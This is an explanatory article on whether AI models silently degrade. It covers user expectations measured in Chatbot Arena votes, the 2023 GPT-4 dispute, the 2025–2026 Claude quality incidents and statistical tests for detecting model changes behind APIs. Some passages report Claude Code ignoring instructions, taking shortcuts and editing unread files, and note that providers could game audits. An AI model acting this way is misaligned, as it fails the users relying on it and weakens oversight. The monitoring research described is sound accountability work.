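| | Plain | With workaround | Freshly tuned | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 80 | 95 | |
| New version | 81 | 81 | 95 | The model no longer needs the workaround |
| New version | 84 | 70 | 95 | The leftover workaround holds the model back |
| New version | 40 | 80 | 95 | The plain request works less well, but the workaround hides it |
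| New version | 40 | 60 | 95 | The capability remains, but users need new wording |
| New version | 60 | 80 | 80 | The capability has dropped, but old prompts don't show it |
| New version | 40 | 60 | 62 | The capability has dropped, and old prompts show it |

The freshly tuned request matters most when both old prompts do worse. Without it, a tester would see 40 and 60 per cent whether the model needed new wording or had lost much of the capability. A low tuned score doesn't prove a loss, but it becomes stronger evidence as more tuning fails, especially if the same effort easily succeeds on the old version.

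None of the studies above reports all six results with a prompt tuned separately for each version. Khan comes close, but he used the same strict rules for every model. The move to Nova 2 Lite included new tuning, but only for the new model, which came from a different company from the old one. Anyone who still has access to the old version can run the test.

### Why does old advice persist?

One reason is that a useless trick can easily seem to work once. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, whether or not the prompt offers a tip. Someone who asks once without the tip and once with it has a one in four chance of getting a wrong answer first and a right one second. If 10,000 people try this, tipping will seem to work for about 2,500 of them. Another 2,500 or so will see the answer get worse, but people are probably less likely to share a trick that failed.

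Few people run the comparisons that would correct such stories. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched ten people without expertise in AI try to improve a chatbot's instructions. The participants tended to test their changes haphazardly and to draw general conclusions from one success or failure.

Careful testers can make mistakes too. Khan's first scoring program took the last number in each answer as the result, so it recorded "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. It misread about 15 per cent of answers in his trial run, which is more than the whole difference in scores between his prompts. Until he fixed the program, any phrase that made a model end its answer with a single number would have seemed to improve its maths.

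Developers have begun to tie their advice to particular models. Anthropic asks readers to assume that a technique listed for a specific model was measured on that model, and to test it before using it on another. OpenAI suggests removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time from a working prompt and rerunning the same tests. Users could likewise note the date and model beside each workaround they save, then try the request without it after an update.

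## Do users' expectations fall or rise over time?

A user who words a request well still has to judge whether the answer is good enough, and what they expect can change over time. If expectations fall as people get used to what current models give them, a model that slowly gets worse would seem as acceptable as before, and its ratings would hide the loss. Expectations may instead rise as AI improves, in which case even a model that hasn't changed would seem worse and its ratings would fall.

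To find out whether users' expectations fall or rise, researchers need people to keep judging the same model for a long time without knowing which model it is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found such judgments in the votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

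### How often did people reject the same models?

Chen and colleagues used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only models with a fixed version, such as OpenAI's dated snapshot gpt-4-0314 or open models whose downloadable files don't change. They left out 23 model names that could refer to a changing model.

They then compared each pair of models only with itself at other dates. This matters because the site kept adding stronger models, which would reduce the overall share of "both are bad" votes even if voters' standards stayed the same. Their basic equation is

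chance of "both are bad" = usual level for that pair + β × months since May 2023

where β is the monthly change. It came to 1.71 percentage points, on an average of 17.1 per cent. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in 2023 and in 2024, and the share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

The speed is less certain than the direction. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately, the share rose by 17.8 points in 15 months, or about 1.2 points a month. The figure of 1.71 mostly describes 2024, because 92 per cent of the votes came from that year.

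People's preferences between the models changed much less. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple rule. If the two answers have qualities q_A and q_B, and r is the lowest quality the voter accepts, the voter rejects both when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose a voter thinks one answer deserves 6 out of 10 and the other 5. If the voter's minimum is 5, they pick the better answer, but if it is 7, they reject both, even though they would still prefer the same one if they had to choose. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no trend. If they had become careless, this share should have moved towards half. The share did fall in the first months of the record, when there were few votes.

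Across the whole site, rising standards almost exactly offset the models' progress. A typical model from August 2024 would score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4 per cent of the time in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024, so that share alone would not have shown the improvement.

### Did the voters change, or their questions?

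The rise could have come from a change in who voted, for instance if enthusiasts came first and sceptics later. Chen and colleagues therefore followed individual voters by network address, although one address can cover a whole household or office. Among the 24,508 addresses that voted over at least a month, the share of rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared votes from the same address on the same pair, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, but this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes and has a plausible range of 1.0 to 3.6.

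People who arrived later were also harsher. Their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived.

Individual judgments can be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a person who scored the same useless reply, which only repeated the prompt, at 47 once and 1 another time. But such errors go in both directions and should largely cancel out over a million votes, so they can't explain a steady rise.

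A more serious alternative explanation is that the questions got harder. As people learn what AI can do, they may ask for more, and the same models would then fail more often. The voting record leaves out the text of the questions but includes their language, whether they involved code or maths, and seven labels for difficulty, such as whether a question needed specialist knowledge. Adjusting for these reduced the rise only slightly, to 1.63 points a month. For easy questions in English with no follow-up, the rise was 1.30 points a month.

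Chen and colleagues also calculated how much the unrecorded features of questions would have to matter to explain the whole rise. On one standard assumption, recorded and unrecorded features together would have to explain 23 per cent of the variation in votes on the same pair of models, whereas the recorded ones explain 2 per cent. Unrecorded features could still matter that much, because the labels are crude and whether two particular models both fail probably depends a great deal on exactly what someone asked.

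Much of the other evidence can be explained by harder questions as well as by stricter voters. A voter can start asking harder questions over time, and newcomers in 2024 may have asked harder questions than newcomers in 2023. Chen and colleagues also found that rejections clearly rose for 17 of the 18 models with the most votes, but harder questions would affect all the models too.

The models' answers may also have changed, because a company can change the product layer around a fixed version. Chen and colleagues checked 40 models for this and found that only eight gave answers of stable length. Answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 got 5.9 per cent longer each month, although the model itself was fixed. Either the product layer had changed or people were asking for different things. Among pairs of models with stable answer lengths, rejections still rose by 1.16 points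 a month.

The website's voting page changed 56 times during the study. Measured only from the trends between these changes, the rise was 1.03 points a month. The rise persisted in every check, and only one check, which used a small set of frequently repeated prompts, was too imprecise to distinguish it from chance. Stricter voters are therefore the best explanation for much of the rise, but harder questions could explain part of it.

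Standards can also fall. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that people rated the same human-written research idea 0.44 points higher in a second round. Ratings of AI-written ideas also seemed to improve after the researchers adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first round of human ratings, but the improvement disappeared once they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea. A company that saw only the ratings of AI-written ideas would have concluded that its system had improved, when in fact the judges had become more lenient.

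### Why might standards rise?

One possibility is contrast, since an answer may seem worse to someone who has just read a better one. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a similar effect. An annotator scoring texts for subjectivity noticed that several very subjective texts in a row led them to score the next ones lower.

Chatbot Arena offers a good test of whether seeing a stronger model makes people judge later answers more harshly, because the site, not the voter, chooses which models appear. Chen and colleagues found that people who had seen a stronger model in their previous vote were no more likely to reject both answers in the next one. However, the previous vote could have been minutes or weeks earlier, so the test could miss an effect that fades quickly.

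People may instead adapt slowly to everything they have used. In the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, people judge things against a reference point that combines their past experiences. This would explain why newcomers were harsher from their first vote, since many had probably used chatbots elsewhere. But Chen and colleagues had no record of what else the voters had used. The average strength of the models on the site also rose almost in a straight line, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of anything else that grew over the same months.

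Rejections rose most around two launches, by about 5 points when GPT-4o appeared on the site in May 2024 and by 8.7 points when a newer ChatGPT model appeared that August. Better models may have raised people's standards, but the August launch also coincided with a surge in traffic. When GPT-4 Turbo arrived in April, rejections fell by 1.3 points.

Hedonic adaptation is a similar idea about satisfaction. People get used to improvements, such as a higher income, and their happiness returns towards its earlier level. Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, apply this to AI, but their paper proposes a conceptual model and doesn't measure users' satisfaction. They suggest that satisfaction S grows with the logarithm of capability C:

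S = k × log(C) + b

Under this formula, each doubling of capability adds the same amount of satisfaction. The formula alone doesn't explain why people would become less satisfied with an unchanged model, because if C stays the same, so does S. That requires their other rule, in which a person's reference point R moves towards what they experience:

new R = old R + γ × (C − old R)

Here γ is the speed of adaptation. If the models a person uses keep improving, R rises and an unchanged model falls further behind it. If a model gets worse, R falls. Suppose a user is used to a capability of 100, an update reduces it to 80, and γ is 0.25 a month. The gap between what the user expects and what they get starts at 20 but is less than 4 after six months, by which time the user has almost stopped noticing the loss.

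So the same process could raise people's standards where their experience of AI improves and lower them where it gets worse. The votes on Chatbot Arena come from a period when AI was improving quickly, so they are evidence only about the effect of improving experience.

Fading novelty may also make users harder to please. According to *Not Just Novelty* (2024), people's desire to use a new technology is often high at first and then declines. On Chatbot Arena, people who had voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month. But fading novelty on the site can't explain why later newcomers were harsher on their first vote than earlier ones.

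### Do people count more answers as bad when bad answers become rare?

People may also widen their idea of a bad answer as bad answers become less common. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones gradually became rarer for some students, who then began to call some purple dots blue. Neither warning people about the change nor paying them to be consistent prevented this. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer dots blue.

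The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If people judge AI this way, they would start counting mediocre answers as bad once the terrible ones were mostly gone. That could keep the share of rejected answers steady while the models improved, as happened on Chatbot Arena.

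But the effect depends on whether people learn if their answers were right. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot experiment but told people after each dot whether they were correct. With feedback, people called fewer dots blue when blue ones became rare. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice they are wrongly calling purple dots blue and become more cautious.

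AI users get feedback on some tasks but not others. A programmer often finds out whether a program runs, but someone who reads a summary may never learn what it left out. If results from experiments with coloured dots carry over to AI, people might become stricter about summaries while overlooking more of the rare faults in code, but those experiments are weak evidence for this.

According to Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), researchers also don't know whether people's categories change permanently or only while they are seeing a particular mix of examples. People in the dot experiment made hundreds of judgements in a row, but Chatbot Arena users cast an average of about three votes each on the fixed models, so any widening of their categories would have to come mostly from their use of AI elsewhere.

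### How do names and descriptions affect ratings?

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names, but ordinary users usually know which model they have chosen and may have read that it is the best yet. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such information. They gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models and a page describing either that model or a stronger or weaker one. Each person then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

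Before starting the three tasks, people whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for people whose model had been undersold. The gap narrowed afterward but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description made no clear difference.

People's opinions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, and the quality of their work didn't predict the change. However, GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human judges (a correlation of about 0.30, similar to the agreement between the judges). With such a noisy measure, a link between quality and opinion would be hard to detect. People whose models were oversold also had weaker ones on average, so some of the narrowing may reflect real differences between the models.

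The word "new" can be enough to change people's preferences. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) asked 48 people to compare pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two products in each pair worked identically and differed only in appearance and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77 per cent of people preferred the "new" one, depending on the product. People rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6 per cent higher than the other.

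These effects appeared before the current generation of chatbots. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI was adapting the task to help them. These people expected to do better, and they still had that expectation after they finished.

The evidence on negative descriptions is mixed. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers told people the same chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives. Only 24 per cent of those told it was manipulative thought it was malicious. Morabito and colleagues, by contrast, found that underselling a model lowered people's first impression of its intelligence more than overselling raised it.

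"Expectations" can mean two things with opposite effects. People tend to rate the same answers more kindly if they believe that the particular model is good, but more harshly if they expect more from AI in general. A company that launched a weaker model as its new flagship might benefit from the kinder ratings for a while. Some participants in Morabito and colleagues' study were in a similar position, because they saw a description of GPT-5 but were using GPT-3.5. Unlike users in a real downgrade, though, they hadn't just lost a better model.

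### Can losses stay hidden if standards are rising?

Rising standards make it less likely that people will quietly accept a large loss at a common task. If people become less satisfied with a model that hasn't changed, they should be even less satisfied with one that has got worse. That inference is reasonable, but Chen and colleagues couldn't test it because the fixed models in their study hadn't lost anything.

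But rising standards can hide small losses. Suppose 1 per cent of requests need a certain ability, and an update reduces success on those requests from 90 to 30 per cent. If users reject every failed answer, the overall rejection rate rises by 0.6 percentage points. On Chatbot Arena, the rejection rate for unchanged models rose by that much about every 11 days. A company that knew about this trend might attribute the increase to users getting pickier and overlook the lost ability.

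Chen and colleagues offer a partial solution. For each of 18 models, they used votes on other models to estimate the monthly change in rejections, then subtracted that estimate. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A company could do something similar by mixing answers from a fixed old version into its blind ratings. A real loss in the new version would then widen the gap between the two versions' ratings. But the company would need roughly 60,000 ratings of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.6-point gap, unless it looked at the affected requests separately.

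Asking people which of two answers is better avoids the problem of changing standards, but it can't show whether both models have got worse. If two new versions both lose the ability to write a good sonnet, people can still pick the better of two bad ones. A "both are bad" vote records that they were unhappy, but not why, or whether an older model would have done better. If people have stopped asking for sonnets, there are no votes on them.

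People's standards could also rise for common tasks while they forget how well models used to do rare ones. The data support only the first half of this. Rejections rose in all seven of the most common languages and for both weak and strong models. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure the rise separately for rare abilities, and their models were fixed, so none could lose an ability. The idea that people's standards fall for an ability they rarely use is conjecture, although it would follow from Ganuthula and colleagues' rule if people kept a separate reference point for each ability.

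People who joined Chatbot Arena in 2024 were stricter than those who joined in 2023, which is hard to explain if generational amnesia simply makes newcomers easier to please. Still, someone who first used AI after the sonnets got worse might complain about them but would probably assume that AI had never been good at poetry. The surveys of birdwatchers and villagers make this plausible, but none of these studies tested it with AI users.

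The votes also end in August 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, and we don't know whether people's standards have kept rising at the same pace.

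## When users say a model has got worse, how can it be checked?

Several waves of complaints since 2023 that a model has got worse have led to investigations, and some of these found real faults. But a complaint may only mean that the user has become harder to please. Checking one requires finding out what changed and when, and then showing that the change gives worse results on the same task. The change may be in the model itself, in the servers that run it or in the product layer, and a test of one can miss a fault in another.

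### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

By July 2023 many AI enthusiasts believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. Some said OpenAI had weakened it to save money, which the company denied. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of its flaws. He also complained that OpenAI published no release notes, which made it hard for outsiders to know what had changed.

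That month, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and some users took this as proof that they had been right.

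But Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. When they tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly everything composite. In most cases neither version did the divisions. The March version would list the possible divisors and then state that none of them worked. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that nothing in the paper they were checking showed a loss of capability.

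They had made their composite numbers difficult by leaving out any with a factor below 30. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised their paper in October, they added 500 composite numbers drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are easy to spot. The paper's breakdown of right and wrong answers gives these scores:

| GPT-4 version | Primes | Composites | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
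| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

A model could score 84 per cent just by calling a number composite if its last digit was even or 5, and prime otherwise. It would get all the primes right and about 67 per cent of the composites. GPT-4 may not have used this rule, but its score is no evidence that it could do more than that.

The fall also depends on the mix of questions. About 89 per cent of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are composite. If the researchers had drawn all their questions at random from that range, the March version would have scored about 73 per cent. The June version would have scored about 89 per cent, just by almost always answering "composite".

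Telling the model to think step by step, a workaround many people relied on, had still stopped working for this task. Given that instruction, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four. The instruction raised accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent in March but made almost no difference in June.

Other results in the paper also look more like changes in behaviour than in ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the June version added text around the code, and that the researchers hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. Someone copying the code by hand would hardly have noticed, but software that ran each answer automatically would have failed. GPT-4 also refused to give opinions more often, so the share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from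 98 to 23 per cent. Its score on questions that require combining several facts rose from 1 to 38 per cent.

The study therefore didn't settle whether the complaints were right. It compared two labelled versions on a few tasks, which weren't necessarily the ones users had complained about. OpenAI said that most of its measurements had improved but that some tasks might have got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later said they saw no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts. They accepted that this was little comfort to users whose old prompts had stopped working.

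### Three server faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, many people complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models.

The first fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a wrong setting on some servers that occasionally made very unlikely words likely. According to Anthropic, Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer, and code could contain syntax errors. The third was a hidden bug in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips. It affected how Claude Haiku 3.5 chose its next word for almost two weeks.

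The faults affected different models on different dates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. With the first fault, once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One person could therefore keep getting poor responses while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing, and both reports would be accurate.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic had found the causes. By 12 September the company had identified the causes and taken steps against each, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and five days later it published an explanation. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Many users had suspected the company of saving computing power, but Anthropic said it never lowers quality because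 of demand or the time of day (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### What happened to Claude Code in 2026?

In March and April 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code had got worse. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported complaints that it ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. Nine days later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributed the problems to three separate changes to the product layer.

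| Change | Dates | Models affected | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent work |
| Bug that erased earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

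The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained the change in a message inside the program. When users complained, Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible control, but most people stayed on medium. The company eventually restored the old default.

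Those figures don't necessarily mean that most people were happy with medium effort, because some didn't know about the change. When Cherny, the head of Claude Code, discussed it on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, one programmer replied that they had noticed only when the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work. Anyone who knew about the setting could get the old quality back by changing it, so the model had kept the capability.

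The second change was meant to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. But a bug made the program keep deleting it at every later turn, so the model continued with less and less information about what it had been trying to do. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits sooner, because the servers had to reprocess text that they would otherwise have stored.

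This was ordinary for some heavy users, although Anthropic described it as a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open when he read the explanation, and estimated he spent more time in old sessions than new ones.

The third change was a hidden instruction that limited the model to 25 words between uses of its tools and usually 100 words in its final reply. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the hidden instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

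### Why did Anthropic's own tests miss the faults?

Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March, but at first couldn't tell them apart from the normal ups and downs of user feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many employees used a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the reasoning bug, and one of them hid it even when staff tested the public build. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Even after Anthropic started looking for the bug, it took more than a week to find the cause.

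The company says its users made the fixes possible, especially those who sent reports from inside the program or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. An example that failed again when engineers ran it could help them find the cause, while a general complaint that Claude Code felt stupid gave them little information.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers felt the company had been "gaslighting" them and cancelled their subscriptions. Many suspected it was rationing computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its systems, but has said it doesn't deliberately make its models worse.

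Nolan also cites measurements from two security companies, but neither gives much evidence about these faults. Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52 per cent of coding tasks, compared with 51 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 50 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Those scores are almost the same, and they compare different models, not the same tool before and after March. The head of TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code, but nobody else can check that figure without the tasks and the scoring method.

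Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public build, to run a broad set of tests for every change to the hidden instructions, and to introduce risky changes gradually. These steps would make faults like the three in the table easier to catch, but they would help less with a loss that no test covers.

### What one programmer's logs showed

Some users collected their own evidence. The most detailed analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions from 30 January to 1 April. It counts what the model did, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how good the old version was.

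The most useful measure is how many files the model read for each edit it made, because a careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing it. The model read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 over the next two weeks. The share of edits made to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6 to 34 per cent. The programmer using the model also interrupted it more than six times as often per action as before.

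The logs also record a workaround, a script the programmer wrote to detect phrases such as "should I continue?", stop the model from finishing and tell it to carry on. It did this 173 times in 17 days. If it worked, it hid the problem from anyone counting finished tasks, but the script's own log recorded it. The analysis emphasises that the script never fired before 8 March, but the programmer wrote it in response to these failures, so it may not have existed earlier.

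There are good reasons for caution, including that Claude itself wrote the analysis. The programmer's work also changed during the same weeks, from running at most three sessions at a time on two projects to running ten or more at a time across ten projects. The early period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the two weeks after 7 March. The number of files read per edit fell most sharply between the first week and the second, from 21.8 to 6.3, before any of the changes that Anthropic later blamed. A new project may need more reading than a familiar one, so the work itself could explain some of the decline.

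The biggest problem is that the dates don't fit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) finds that the symptoms in an audit with the same figures, which Stella Laurenzo published on GitHub, closely match Anthropic's three causes. But the number of files read per edit had already fallen by more than half before 4 March, when the first of the three changes took effect.

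Cherny offered another explanation in his reply on Hacker News. On 9 February, Claude Code had begun letting the new Opus 4.6 decide how long to reason. This fits the timing better, although Cherny said Anthropic had evaluated the change carefully and that it tended to work better than a fixed limit. He rejected the main explanation suggested in the analysis, an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. He said the update changed only what people saw, and that the missing text in the logs had probably misled Claude when it analysed them.

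The logs count against the popular theory that Claude got worse during American working hours because the servers were busy. After 8 March, the estimated amount of reasoning was about 18 per cent lower outside working hours than during them. The estimates were based on the length of a coded signature attached to the hidden reasoning. The signature's length had closely tracked the reasoning's length while both were visible, but the estimates varied a lot from hour to hour.

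Users who complained in spring 2026 were therefore right that Claude Code had got worse, but Anthropic's account doesn't explain everything they reported. To find out what happened in February, someone would need to run the same tasks on the same code with the January and February versions of both the model and Claude Code.

### The unconfirmed complaints of autumn 2026

Users began complaining about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within days of its release in September 2026. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, reports that users who had praised the model now said it had become stupid. Chinese-speaking users seemed to be worst affected, and many believed OpenAI was passing their requests to weaker models. After an app update on 15 September, some said the problem had eased but not gone away. The article suggests that a shortage of computing power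 or deliberate limits may be to blame, but gives no evidence for either.

The article recommends a web page that tries to identify the model behind an answer. Users put three random challenges from the page to GPT-6 Astra and paste the replies back. The test works because models are poor at choosing random numbers, and each model tends to favour different ones. It could in principle reveal that a weaker model had answered. It is less suited to detecting whether the right model was reasoning for less time, as happened with Claude Code. A change in hidden instructions might also alter the numbers and cause a false alarm.

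In November, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reported a poll of Android Authority readers that drew more than 1,200 votes. Over 60 per cent of voters said Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months, just under 20 per cent said it hadn't, and 14.6 per cent weren't sure.

The poll shows that many of the site's readers were unhappy, but not that Gemini had changed. People chose whether to vote, and those with a grievance had more reason to. The site had already published an article about claims that Gemini was getting "dumber". The poll also seems to have had no separate option for people who thought Gemini had improved. Visitors to Chatbot Arena became more dissatisfied even with fixed models, so a majority could say "worse" about an unchanged model. One reader estimated that answers had become about five times less comprehensive, which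 the reader could test by rerunning prompts from old conversations and comparing the lengths of the answers.

No published investigation has yet found a cause for either set of complaints. The closest thing to a later finding is about the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes mostly negative feedback on a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". These complaints are about how a more capable model behaves, so they don't confirm that OpenAI had weakened the September version or replaced it with another.

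### How can outsiders detect a silent change?

Outsiders can send a model the same prompts every day and watch for changes in the answers, even though they can't inspect the company's servers. Researchers do this through a programming interface, or API, which lets software send requests directly to the model. Because answers to the same prompt vary even when the model hasn't changed, the tester has to compare the whole range of answers rather than single ones.

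The most direct way to check is to collect many answers to the same prompts at two times and test whether both sets could have come from the same model. One such method, Model Equality Testing, uses 25 prompts, compares the answers character by character or word by word, and counts how often they differ. It needs a lot of answer text but no other data.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the company. The tester also runs a genuine copy of the model and collects many answers to each prompt from it. The tester scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the genuine model, then sees where the company's answer ranks. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest if the two models are the same, but they tend to cluster if the company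 is using a compressed copy. In the paper's experiments, the method beat Model Equality Testing and one other method with the same number of queries. It also works with everyday prompts, so a dishonest company can't easily recognise the test and give it special treatment. But it requires a copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models such as Claude and GPT-6.

A much cheaper method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send just the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the likeliest alternatives. They repeat this several times and average the logarithm of each token's probability. The size of the change between two dates is

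S = (1/n) × Σ |old average − new average|

where n is the number of different tokens they saw. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed. The researchers therefore shuffle the old and new measurements together many times and check how often chance alone produces an S as large as the real one. This method could detect a model that had received a single step of further training. However, only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, gave out the probabilities.

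### Prompts on which a model is nearly undecided

A later method, B3IT, gets similar sensitivity from the text alone. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens have almost equal probability. They set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, as low as it will go. On most prompts the model then always gives the same answer, but on these "border inputs" it switches between two.

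The reason they are so sensitive lies in how a model turns its scores for two tokens into probabilities:

probability of A / probability of B = exp((score of A − score of B) / temperature)

Suppose the temperature is 0.001 and tokens A and B have equal scores, so the model picks each half the time. If a small change to the model raises A's score by 0.01, the ratio of their probabilities becomes exp(10), and the model picks A about 22,000 times as often as B. On an ordinary prompt, where A was already ahead by 1, the same change would make no visible difference.

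To find border inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample each of these 50 times as a reference. Later checks use five such prompts, three times each. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two answers to each prompt, it will give three identical answers to any one prompt a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts in only about one in a thousand checks.

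The table compares the methods. The accuracy score is how often a method ranks a changed model above an unchanged one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What it needs | Cost per year | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Text answers | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text answers | $146 | 0.67 |
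| Tracking token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | Text answers, control of the temperature | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The first three scores come from the 2025 paper and the last from the 2026 paper, which tested more models and included some smaller changes, so small differences between the two papers' scores mean little. With the temperature at zero, Model Equality Testing scored higher in the 2026 paper, at 0.88, and cost $67 a year. The researchers made all the changes themselves, to open models with at most 9 billion parameters, so the scores may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

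Both methods have also found likely changes in real services. The researchers who tracked probabilities on 189 services for more than four months found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. B3IT found eight lasting changes on 53 services in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of these, in which a company began sending requests for one Mistral model to a completely different one. The B3IT researchers found usable prompts on about three quarters of the services they searched, but they left out the more expensive ones, where the leading models usually are.

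### What would these monitors have missed?

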